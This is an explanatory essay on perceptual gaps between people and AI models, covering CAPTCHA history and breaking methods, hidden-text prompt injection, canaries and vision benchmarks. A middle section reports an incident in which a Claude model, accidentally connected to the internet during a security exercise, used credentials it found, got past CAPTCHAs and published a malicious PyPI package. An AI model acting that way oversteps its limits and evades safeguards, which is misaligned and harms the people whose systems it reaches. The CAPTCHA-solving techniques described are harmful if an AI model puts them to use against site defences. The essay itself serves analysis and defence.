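# Using perceptual differences between people and AI models for security and oversight

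## How people and AI models perceive differently, and what a safeguard needs

A perceptual gap exists when people reliably perceive a pattern that a given AI model misses in the same material, or when the model registers a signal that people cannot see. Security engineers have used such gaps for more than two decades. The best-known example is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Websites use it to keep bots out of sign-up forms and ticket sales. Newer uses include hidden text that exposes reviewers who handed their work to a chatbot. Attackers can also exploit perceptual gaps by showing a model something that the person supervising it never sees.

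Two kinds of AI matter most here. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An AI agent is a model that acts through software, for example by clicking and typing in a browser. Both receive their input as numbers, and the conversion into numbers explains some of what they miss.

### How images and text become numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for its colour. Most current vision-language models cut this grid into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and relate all the patches to one another over many layers of calculation. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older convolutional networks, which start from small groups of neighbouring pixels and have more trouble processing a picture as a whole.

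According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's 2026 models, uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels makes 1,024 patches. An image of 2048 by 2048 would need 4,096, but one common setting allows only 2,500, so the software shrinks the image to 1600 by 1600 before the model receives it. A coarser setting shrinks images to fit within 512 by 512. Shrinking may remove detail that a person could see by leaning towards the screen. The documentation also warns that the models may misread rotated text, count objects only approximately, and struggle with exact positions, such as those of pieces on a chessboard.

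Software converts text in a similar way. It splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with an identification number. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual method, which builds a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens from the chunks of text that occur most often. The model uses each identification number to look up a list of numbers learned in training, and tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, and "red" may get a different token when it is capitalized or follows a space. Models can also split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another.

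Language models cannot directly access the letters inside a token. This is the standard explanation for a famous failure noted by Barolo, that until recently they could not count the r's in "strawberry". *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by asking eight models that anyone can download for the number of characters in a word. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% for single-token words and 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, which must explain part of the drop. But the benchmark also included random strings matched in length to the English words, and tokenizers split these strings into smaller pieces. Across all the benchmark's tasks, 25 comparisons showed a significant difference between the words and the random strings, and in 23 of them the models found the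 random strings easier, which no person would.

Tokenization probably only partly explains why models miscount letters, though. *CharBench* (2025) tested how well models count a given letter in a word, and found that errors were more closely related to how many times the letter occurred than to how the word was split into tokens.

### The file and the displayed page

Gaps also arise when a person and a model receive different content from the same document. A web page is a file containing text and instructions for displaying it, and a person sees only what the browser displays. The file may hold text in the same colour as the background, text too small to notice, or text that the browser never displays. PDF documents and emails can hide text in much the same ways. A program that extracts the text for a model often passes on everything, including the text a person can't see. An agent that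 works from screenshots receives something closer to what the person sees, although the screenshots may have been shrunk as described above.

A hidden instruction is text in a document, page or image that a model reads but a person looking at it does not see, and that directs the model to do something. A prompt injection occurs when someone places an instruction, hidden or not, in material that a model has to process, and the model follows it. Defenders can also use hidden material. A canary is a harmless planted signal whose later appearance shows that something was read, copied or used. For example, an odd phrase concealed in a document may reappear in an answer that a person claims to have written unaided.

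### Two directions

How a perceptual gap can be used depends on its direction. A website can ask about something that people perceive and models do not, and take a correct answer as a sign that the visitor is human. When a model perceives something that people do not, someone can plant a signal that only a machine will react to. Attackers and defenders both use such signals, which include hidden text, adversarial perturbations (small changes to an input that people hardly notice but that alter a model's output), and backdoor triggers (input patterns that make a model behave in a way someone planted during training).

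Better AI vision makes CAPTCHAs less effective, but it doesn't solve the problem of text hidden from people, which a strong model reads at least as well as a weak one. Changing what the software passes to the model, or what it displays to the person, closes that gap.

People and models also perceive some things similarly. Yang and colleagues describe networks, trained only to recognise objects in photographs, that respond to some illusions of brightness and size much as people do. They also describe pictures that look like famous illusions but contain none, such as two arcs that really do differ in length. People easily see that there is no illusion. Early vision-language models nearly always reported one, and somewhat later models, including GPT-4o, still did so about half the time, apparently because the pictures resembled ones that usually come with that answer.

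### Why models see differently, and whether this is changing

The best-known explanation for differences in vision is that people rely more on shape and AI models rely more on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and four convolutional networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time.

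The cause seemed to lie in the training. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture alone is often enough to identify the object. A network restricted to fragments of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole collection in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object, a similarly restricted network managed 10%. After retraining on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 chose shape 81% of the time. A model learns whatever cues solve its training task, which may not be the cues people use.

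Later work has disputed parts of this, and texture bias is now out of date as a general description of AI vision. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenges the original conclusion with tests that suppress cues in a controlled way, and notes that newer designs, including vision-language models, rely less on texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) brought a network's preference for shape close to the human level by modelling its training on how human sight develops.

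A preference for shape is a coarse measure, however. Researchers also ask whether models fail on the same images as people. They cannot simply count agreements, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of images even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

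A value of 0 means that two observers' successes and failures overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a standard set of distorted images. The average was 0.43 between two people and 0.28 between people and a large CLIP-type model, which learns from images paired with captions. Blurring the images before giving them to the model raised its score to 0.37, with no retraining. The people had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and the blur left roughly the detail that human eyes can take in over that time.

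The blur also cut the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as human accuracy. This suggests a limit on how human-like a very accurate model can be, because a model that makes no mistakes cannot make the same ones people do.

The evidence on recent commercial models is mixed. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on black silhouettes from the 2018 experiments. Thirty-four named the objects more accurately than people did, but only four matched the error consistency between people, which was 0.49. Newer versions were not steadily more human-like. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.59, 4.7 scored 0.33, and 4.8 scored 0.39, though some of that variation may be noise because the test used only 80 images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on many kinds of distortion. Models combining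 vision and language came closest to people overall, but none approached the agreement among people. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) found a similar pattern in 69 models that judge distance from a single picture. The most accurate models were not the ones whose errors looked most human.

People and the best current models describe ordinary scenes about equally well, which leaves a safeguard little difference to exploit. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares human descriptions of film stills showing complicated social situations with those of nine models released between 2017 and 2025. The early models did worse than the weakest human descriptions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 came close to the best ones, and did similarly well on pictures that had never been online. The main remaining difference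 was that models and people sometimes depended on different regions of the image, which the researchers found by covering a third of it at a time. A test that people pass and current models fail therefore needs unusual material, and may need new material when the next model comes out.

### The model and the system around it

An AI system can sometimes use tools to make up for what its model cannot perceive. Many agents can write and run code, so an agent that may be unable to count the letters in a long word from its tokens can count them accurately with a one-line program. Ordinary image-processing software can measure colours, sharpen faint contrasts or compare successive frames of a video, and then give the model a result it can read. In the blurring experiment, filtering the images changed the model's answers without any change to the model itself. A safeguard that relies on what a model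 cannot see must therefore still work when the model has tools.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a refusal as inability. OpenAI states that its system blocks the submission of CAPTCHAs for safety reasons, so a test that gets no answer from that system measures the company's policy rather than the model's ability. An attacker with an equally able model and no such policy may solve the CAPTCHA.

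### What a passed test is worth

The usual measure of a CAPTCHA is the pass rate, the share of test items solved at the first attempt. On its own it does not show how much a website learns from a pass. Suppose that people pass with probability h and machines with probability m, and that a share p of visitors are people. Out of all visitors, hp are people who pass and m(1 − p) are machines that pass. The probability that a visitor who passed is a person is therefore:

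P(person | pass) = hp / (hp + m(1 − p))

Suppose people pass a test 93% of the time and make up half of a website's visitors. If machines pass 40% of the time, about 70% of visitors who pass are people. If machines pass 90% of the time, that figure drops to 51%, so passing reveals almost nothing beyond the original 50% chance that a visitor is a person. The mix of visitors also matters. If machines pass 40% of the time but only one visitor in ten is a person, only 21% of those who pass are people.

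Retries make things worse for the website. Over k independent attempts, a machine passes at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − m)^k

A machine that passes a single test 40% of the time gets through 78% of the time if it has three attempts. If everybody gets three attempts in the first example, the 70% falls to about 56%. The formula assumes that failing one attempt doesn't change the chance of failing the next. This is nearly true of a program that guesses, but a model that cannot perceive the pattern at all will keep failing however often it tries.

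The same arithmetic applies to detectors that look for machines. Their typical error is the false positive, flagging someone or something they should not. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and one document in twenty is AI-written, about 83% of its flags are correct. The other 17% fall on people who did nothing wrong, and whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to those people.

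### Four questions about a safeguard

The practical value of a perceptual gap depends on four questions. One is how large the gap is between the people who will actually take the test and the complete systems that attackers can use. A pass rate for last year's model without tools doesn't measure how well either performs.

It also matters whether the safeguard depends on secrecy. A canary in a document stops working on anyone who knows to look for it, but a visual puzzle may still work after it is published if models cannot perceive the pattern. Any safeguard is harder to maintain against an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works and adjusts to it. Tests against attackers who know nothing about the safeguard can greatly overstate the protection it provides.

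A safeguard also depends on how much it costs an attacker to close the gap. That might take a new training run, or a few lines of code that strip invisible text from a file. An attacker may skip even a cheap fix if each success earns a fraction of a cent, but may pay for an expensive one to get into a bank account.

Finally, it matters whether the defender or the attacker can adapt last. A website can replace its CAPTCHA as soon as bots begin to solve it. But an artist who has published an altered picture cannot recall the copies, so anyone who has one can wait for better tools to overcome the alteration.

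## CAPTCHAs on real websites, from distorted words to image grids

CAPTCHAs have gone through several generations since 2000. Each relied on a task that people did easily and software did badly, until researchers published a program that did it well enough to pass the test.

### Distorted words

In 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Gimpy to keep advertising bots out of Yahoo's chat rooms. It showed visitors a picture of seven bent, overlapping dictionary words and required them to type three. Yahoo adopted a simpler version, EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single distorted word on a cluttered background. Both tests relied on people's ability to read letters that are warped, touching or partly covered.

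Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues (2003) gave the idea a theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. They borrowed it from cryptography, where a code counts as secure if breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem that has defeated the experts. In their definition, a test is a CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a share α of people pass it with a probability greater than β.
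- Any program that passes with a probability greater than η could be turned into a solution to an AI problem that researchers agree is hard.

They argued that the public would gain whether or not programs could pass the test, because websites could use an unbroken test to tell people from programs, and breaking it would mean AI had advanced. They also wanted the code and data behind a CAPTCHA to be public, so that its strength would not depend on secrecy.

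The first advance came the same year, when Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik (2003) described a program in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* that read EZ-Gimpy's word 92% of the time and passed the full Gimpy 33% of the time. Even a 33% pass rate is a serious failure for a website that allows retries, since a program with three independent attempts would get through about 70% of the time.

Distorted text survived for another decade because websites crowded the letters together. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues showed in 2005 that computers already recognised single distorted characters at least as well as people did, but software still had trouble finding where one letter ended and the next began. In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad separated the letters with simple image processing and estimated that a program could pass more than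 60% of the time. Their attack exploited regularities in how Microsoft cluttered its text, without solving the general problem of reading cluttered text. The 2003 theory had not allowed for such a shortcut.

reCAPTCHA, a service Google bought in 2009, used words from scanned books that text-recognition software had failed to read. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google (2013) designed a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and the same design read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. Google cited the result in December 2014, when it introduced a replacement for the distorted-word test.

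### The checkbox and the image grid

The replacement was a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Because software can tick a box, Google scored each visitor on browser information and behaviour, and showed a puzzle only to those it distrusted. In doing so, Google gave up the principle that a CAPTCHA's workings should be public.

To solve the puzzle, users usually had to select every square in a grid of photographs that contained a given object, such as a traffic light. This relied on people's ability to recognise everyday objects from any angle and in any light. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Suphannee Sivakorn, Iasonas Polakis and Angelos Keromytis solved about 71% of these grids automatically, in roughly 19 seconds each. They also showed that a program could pass the checkbox without a puzzle, because the score depended heavily on the browser's history.

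For *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer (2024) of ETH Zurich took a freely available object-recognition network and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled images. This small training set was enough because Google's grids used only a limited range of objects. Their program passed reCAPTCHA 100% of the time. It sometimes chose the wrong squares, but reCAPTCHA responds to a mistake by showing another grid, and the program needed about as many grids as people did. Like earlier researchers, the team found that cookies and browsing history strongly affected how hard a visitor had to work.

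Some companies switched to logic puzzles. A visitor might have to turn an animal to face the way a hand is pointing, slide a piece into a gap, or pick the odd one out. These puzzles relied on people's ability to understand an unfamiliar instruction and reason about how objects relate. Researchers beat individual puzzles with purpose-built programs, but a company could change the puzzle and make the attacker start again. Changing the puzzle stopped being effective once general-purpose models could interpret the new instructions.

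### People and bots compared

By 2023, published attacks were better than people at solving CAPTCHAs. The main evidence is *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, which Andrew Searles and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference. Schneier (2023) reproduces its abstract in *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*. The researchers checked which CAPTCHAs popular websites used, then had 1,400 participants solve a total of 14,000 unmodified CAPTCHAs. Some participants solved them as a standalone task and others while creating an account. The setting seemed to make a difference, although the researchers warned of confounding factors. They also tracked participants who gave up partway.

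For the CAPTCHA types with data on both people and bots, people were right 50% to 85% of the time and bots 85% to 100%, according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. People and bots did not take the same test, since the human figures came from the study itself and the bot figures came from earlier papers. The researchers behind those papers attacked the versions available at the time and had good reason to publish their best results. An ordinary spammer's program may do much worse.

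If the figures are even roughly right, however, passing is no longer evidence that a visitor is human. Suppose half of a website's visitors are people, who pass 70% of the time, and the other half are bots, which pass 95% of the time. Then people make up only 42% of the visitors who pass, compared with 86% of those who fail.

### Solvers that need no special training

In 2023, an attacker still needed a different program for each kind of puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh and colleagues, 2025) presented Halligan, a single system that can solve many kinds. Halligan converts a puzzle into a simplified description of what is on the screen and what a user can change, then searches through the possible answers, using a vision-language model (GPT-4o) to compare them. Its designers tested it on 2,600 challenges of 26 types, chosen partly for their popularity among the top million websites.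 It solved 1,577 of them (60.7%) without examples or training on any of them.

Halligan's 1,023 failures show how narrow the remaining gap was. In 27% of them, the answer was nearly right, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count off by one. Another 21% came from mistakes by the object-detection software Halligan used, and 48% came from comparing possible answers incorrectly. Fewer than 4% came from misunderstanding the instructions, which was supposed to be the hard part of logic puzzles. Halligan's speed did not distinguish it from people either. Once it had described a puzzle, it typically took 4.5 seconds to find an answer and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, while people take between 3 and 42 seconds depending on the type of puzzle.

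If every challenge were equally hard, three attempts would raise Halligan's success rate from 60.7% to 94%. The real figure is probably lower, because Halligan did much worse on some types of challenge than on others and would keep failing on the hard ones. But an attacker can often choose which websites to target, and so avoid the harder types.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, looked for the types that still held. They gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models could reliably solve puzzles that mainly involved recognising something, such as picking out an animal or identifying a path, at about the cost and speed of a person. Five types stayed hard even with better instructions, worked examples and retries:

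- clicking on items in a given order
- placing a dot at an exact position
- picking out an area
- adding up the spots on dice
- selecting the right patches of a picture

The models often described the correct approach but then gave the wrong coordinates or miscounted. This fits with the weaknesses in judging position and counting that OpenAI documents for its own models. Wang and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign one puzzle that models had been solving more than 95% of the time, and reduced the models' success rate to zero.

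It is unclear how long such types will remain hard. Wang and colleagues tested models without tools, reasoning that no tool can help a model that has misperceived the picture. That seems too strong, given what image-processing tools can add. Halligan already used object-detection software, though the software had faults.

An attacker can also train a model to solve CAPTCHAs. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) first estimated how often an agent would meet each kind of CAPTCHA. They collected the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 categories, and simulated visitors following links at random. They then trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), on artificially generated puzzles. When they weighted the results by how often each category came up, its pass rate was 9.4% higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of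 the general-purpose models they tested. A model this small can run on a single good graphics card, where no AI company can enforce a rule against solving CAPTCHAs.

### Two events in September 2026

On 7 September 2026, an OpenAI developer announced that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by the independent developer Neal Agarwal (Lausson, 2026, *I'm Not a Robot*). The game starts with familiar CAPTCHAs and becomes deliberately absurd. Players have to draw a perfect circle, park a car, and find Waldo on a wall of graffiti. A Ukrainian news report, *ChatGPT Astra преодолела все уровни CAPTCHA*, adds that the model had to pick out AI-generated faces and score at least 85% in a rhythm game, and that it played by clicking and dragging in a browser.

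There is little evidence for this. The claim comes from a post on X by an employee of the company that makes the model, and Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026) does not report the number of attempts, the time taken or any details of the setup.

The same week, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, was supposed to be attacking a fictional company in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and needed an account to do so.

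According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model read a distorted-text CAPTCHA without trouble but spent hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages on the bot protection as a whole. Most of the difficulty came from hCaptcha, a commercial image test in which it had to find the odd animal out, for example among nearly identical crocodiles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same images again and again until the challenge expired. At one point the model lost track of the test because the test had opened in a new window.

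The CAPTCHA delayed Mythos 5 but did not stop it. Anthropic states that the model registered an account and published three versions of the package, and that 15 outside systems installed it. This contradicts Capelouto (2026), who wrote in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the test had "stumped" the model, and InternetUA's article, which opens by crediting ordinary bot protection with stopping it.

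It is harder to establish how long the CAPTCHAs delayed the model, because it was also held up by other obstacles. In Anthropic's timeline, the model met PyPI's bot protection at about action 81 and published the package at around action 1,400, out of 1,881 in total. It spent hundreds of actions looking for an email provider that would accept it and for a phone number to register with. It eventually succeeded with a disposable email address from a provider that PyPI had not blocked.

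### How both reports can be true

Time limits explain part of the difference. InternetUA reports that after Mythos 5 had learned to solve the picture puzzles, the website kept rejecting it. The model reasoned for more than two minutes, and the proof that it had passed expired. It succeeded after it began working faster. Most levels of the game had no such time pressure, although the rhythm game must have required quick reactions.

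Retries could matter even more. To have a 50% chance of clearing all 48 levels with one attempt at each, a player needs a pass rate of about 98.6% per attempt. With five attempts at each level, about 57% is enough. The game does allow retries, since people commenting on Schneier's post describe finding some of its answers by trial and error. Nobody can work out Astra's pass rate without knowing how many retries it needed.

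A commercial CAPTCHA may also use information unrelated to the puzzle, such as the visitor's network address and browser. It can then reject a correct answer or keep serving new puzzles without explaining why. A solver then can't tell whether it misread the picture or answered correctly and failed anyway. In the account that Schneier quotes, Mythos 5 wrote, "SO WHAT THE HELL IS WRONG WITH THE ANSWERS?" A game has no reason to turn bots away and can accept any correct answer.

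The two models also worked under different conditions. Astra could operate a browser directly. Mythos 5 had reached the internet using credentials it found during the exercise, and was trying to create an account from inside a system that nobody had set up for browsing. Each report concerns one model on one occasion, and Schneier himself concluded that "it's hard to know what to believe right now."

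Mythos 5 had trouble telling apart the animals in hCaptcha's pictures. But in a test on a real website, the time limit and hidden checks may do as much as the picture to keep a model out.

### Paying people to solve them

Instead of using a model, an attacker can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving services employ workers, mostly in low-wage countries, who receive a CAPTCHA from a customer's program and send back the answer within seconds. Marti Motoyama and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought solutions from several services and found retail prices as low as $1 per thousand. Prices have not risen much since, even though the puzzles have become harder. In the mid-2020s, 2Captcha, one of the best-known services, advertised reCAPTCHA v2 solutions at roughly $1 to $3 per thousand. Wang and colleagues note that such services have begun to combine human workers with AI models.

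This limits what any CAPTCHA can achieve, even one that no model can solve. As long as ordinary people can pass the test, a pass cannot cost much more than hiring one of them for half a minute. Better puzzles can stop AI from lowering that price further, but they cannot keep out an attacker willing to pay a fifth of a cent.

### The cost to everyone else

Twenty seconds of a legitimate visitor's time, valued at $15 an hour, is worth about 8 cents, some 40 times what an attacker pays to get past one CAPTCHA at $2 per thousand. The internet company Cloudflare estimated in 2021 that people together spend about 500 years on CAPTCHAs every day, assuming 32 seconds per test and one test per internet user every ten days. Cloudflare was promoting an alternative at the time, and its assumption about how often people see a test is little more than a guess, but even a tenth of its estimate would be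 50 years every day.

CAPTCHAs are hardest on people with disabilities. A blind person cannot solve a visual CAPTCHA, and the usual alternative is a recording of words or digits spoken over noise. Elie Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, found that audio tests took people 28 seconds on average, compared with 10 for pictures. When three people took the same audio test, all three gave the same answer only 31% of the time, compared with 71% for pictures. Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender (2009) found that blind participants failed more than half of audio CAPTCHAs at the first attempt. This was partly because the software that reads the page aloud to blind people spoke over the recording as participants moved from the play button to the answer box. A better interface raised their success rate by 59%. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither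 version.

Audio tests have also weakened security. *unCaptcha* (Kevin Bock and colleagues, 2017) solved reCAPTCHA's audio challenges 85% of the time using ordinary speech-recognition services. When a website offers both audio and picture tests, attackers can choose the easier one, so improvements in speech recognition undermined picture tests too. Making the audio harder would have kept out more blind people.

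爱范儿 compares a good CAPTCHA to a bear-proof rubbish bin, which has to keep out the cleverest bear and still open for the least able visitor. Software has become much better at solving CAPTCHAs since 2000, while people have not.

### Does it help to raise the price of abuse?

Defenders of CAPTCHAs reasonably reply that a CAPTCHA doesn't have to be unbeatable, as long as it makes abuse cost more than it earns. Motoyama and colleagues proposed judging CAPTCHAs this way, by comparing the market price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects.

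Suppose each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability m. The attacker needs 1/m attempts on average, so each success costs c/m. If a success earns v, the attack pays only when:

v > c/m

A website can therefore deter abuse by making attempts more expensive, making them fail more often, or reducing what a success is worth. At $2 per thousand solutions, with nine in ten accepted, each accepted solution costs about 0.22 cents. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each comment would lose money at that price, and would have to spend about $2,200 up front to post a million comments. But the charge would hardly matter to a ticket tout who makes $50 on a resold seat, or to someone using stolen passwords to break into bank accounts.

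A CAPTCHA that fails against every state-of-the-art solver may still block most of the junk a small website receives. A forum administrator commenting on Schneier's 2023 post reported that CAPTCHA tools were still blocking hundreds of fake registrations a day, although the single checkbox no longer worked. Most of those bots were presumably crude programs whose owners would not spend even a fraction of a cent on a forum. The published attacks provide little evidence of how common such bots are, because researchers test the best solver they can build.

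The argument is weaker against an AI agent with a particular goal. Mythos 5 had a task to complete and kept going for more than a thousand actions, without weighing the cost of an account against its value. The computing time would have made spamming unprofitable. The delay would have helped if somebody had used it to notice what was happening, but nobody did. The defence that worked came later, when PyPI removed the package within an hour of its release. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that had installed it by then belonged to security companies, which routinely download new packages to check them for malicious code.

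## Simple vision tests that models failed, and how fast their scores rose

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, show how long a perceptual gap lasts more clearly than CAPTCHAs do, because websites keep changing their CAPTCHA puzzles and hidden checks affect who passes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several benchmarks of visual tasks that people found easy and the best models mostly failed. Newer models have since been tested on some of the same questions.

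### Puzzles for young children

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced BabyVision, a set of 388 picture puzzles modelled on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver has to say which bin each item is connected to. Others involve counting the blocks in a stack or finding the shadow that matches a figure. The puzzles require almost no reading or general knowledge.

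Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the benchmark. When it came out in January 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Children aged 3 to 12 also took 20 of the puzzles. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, though all the children came from one school.

In the bin puzzle, Gemini switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models in effect translate a picture into words before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words describe badly, such as the exact path of a curve. This explanation fits many of the errors, but another of their experiments suggests it is incomplete. They had three image generators draw the answers to 280 of the puzzles instead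 of describing them. The best generator got 18.3% right, and none solved any maze or line-connecting puzzle. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped most with these puzzles.

Scores still rose quickly. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published BabyVision results for five models that could write and run Python programs as they worked. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi's own K3 85.7%. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available on 23 October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026) and had reportedly reached 95.4% with Python by November. That is slightly above the adult average, whereas the best model ten months earlier had failed half the puzzles.

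The January models apparently had no access to Python, but Kimi's only reported BabyVision scores are from tests with it. Some of the rise may therefore come from using Python.

### Clocks

In September 2025, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test in which a model sees 180 analogue clocks and has to tell the time. The hands on 37 of them show an impossible time, which the model should point out.

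People read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%. GPT-5 scored 8.4%, and Grok 4 scored 0.7% after it labeled 63.3% of the clocks impossible. More reasoning made little difference to the models' scores.

These percentages match whole numbers of the 143 clocks that showed a possible time: 19 for Gemini, 12 for GPT-5 and one for Grok 4. The main score therefore seems to leave out the impossible clocks. If it had included them, a program that called every clock impossible would have scored 21%, more than any model.

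The size of the gap also depends on which clocks a test uses. A year earlier, GPT-4o had scored 54.8% on a Chinese test of dashboard reading that included clocks and gauges, according to The Decoder. GPT-4o was older than any of the leading models on ClockBench, so ClockBench must be much harder.

The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, came out in April, about seven months after ClockBench. It reports that the best model read 50.6% of the clocks correctly, still far below people's score.

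### What code tools add

ZeroBench gives a better idea of how much tools help. Jonathan Roberts and colleagues released it in February 2025 with 100 questions chosen because leading models failed them. A typical question requires several steps, such as finding certain items in a cluttered photograph, reading the numbers on them and combining the results. All 20 models they tested scored 0% on the first attempt.

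That zero slightly exaggerates the models' weakness, because ZeroBench includes only questions that those models got wrong. A different model of equal ability would probably get a few right. Many of the questions are also laborious for people, so ZeroBench measures a perceptual gap less cleanly than BabyVision or ClockBench does.

Python roughly doubled five models' ZeroBench scores in Kimi's July results, which count a question as solved if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. Claude Fable 5 went from 23% without Python to 46% with it, Kimi K3 from 23% to 41%, GPT-5.5 from 22% to 41%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 17% to 35%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 17% to 34%.

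It helped much less on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, where it added 1.6 to 5.3 points. On CharXiv, which tests the reading of scientific charts, it added 4.5 to 9.4 points. The gains probably differ because a program can enlarge part of a picture, count the pixels of one colour or measure an angle, which helps most when the hard part is looking closely.

### Shapes that only motion reveals

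*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 short videos in which every frame looks like random noise. A typical video contains a word that viewers can see only while the video is playing.

To make such a video, the researchers mark which pixels belong to the word and generate two sheets of random black and white dots. Dots from one sheet fill the word and drift in one direction, while dots from the other fill the background and drift in the opposite direction. If v is the speed of the drift, the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y) in frame t is:

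F(x, y, t) = A(x, y + vt) inside the word

F(x, y, t) = B(x, y − vt) outside it

A and B are the two sheets, which wrap around at the edges. Any single frame is a patchwork of random dots, whatever the word is. The word appears only when someone compares frames, because its dots all shift one way and the rest shift the other. People do this without effort because human vision groups things that move together. Other videos hide the outline of an object in the same way, and 57 of them show moving scenes, in which some areas of noise drift and the rest stay still.

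Six people watched every video and identified 98.0% of them correctly. More than 25 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. The models still scored 0% when the researchers accepted several possible answers for pictures and scenes and had another model judge whether an answer was close enough. Models in the Qwen family tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video showed.

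The models failed partly because many systems give a model only a sample of a video's frames. For example, *TimeBlind*, another video benchmark, gave GPT-5 one frame per second in some tests. At that rate, a four-second video becomes about four pictures of noise. People also fail at that rate. In a smaller experiment, their accuracy fell from 95.0% at 20 frames per second to 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and zero at 1.

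But four models still scored 0% at up to 30 frames per second, so sampling cannot be the only cause. Upadhyay and colleagues point to the way models process video. Most first summarise each frame and only then relate the frames to one another. A summary of a patch of noise is unlikely to keep every dot's exact position, which a model needs to work out which way the dots moved.

Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two models on up to 1,100 of these videos, but both still scored 0% on new ones. They then trained two vision networks on a simpler task, telling whether a video contained anything besides noise. Both networks stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing, even on their training videos. The researchers conclude that the models' basic design prevents them from seeing the shapes.

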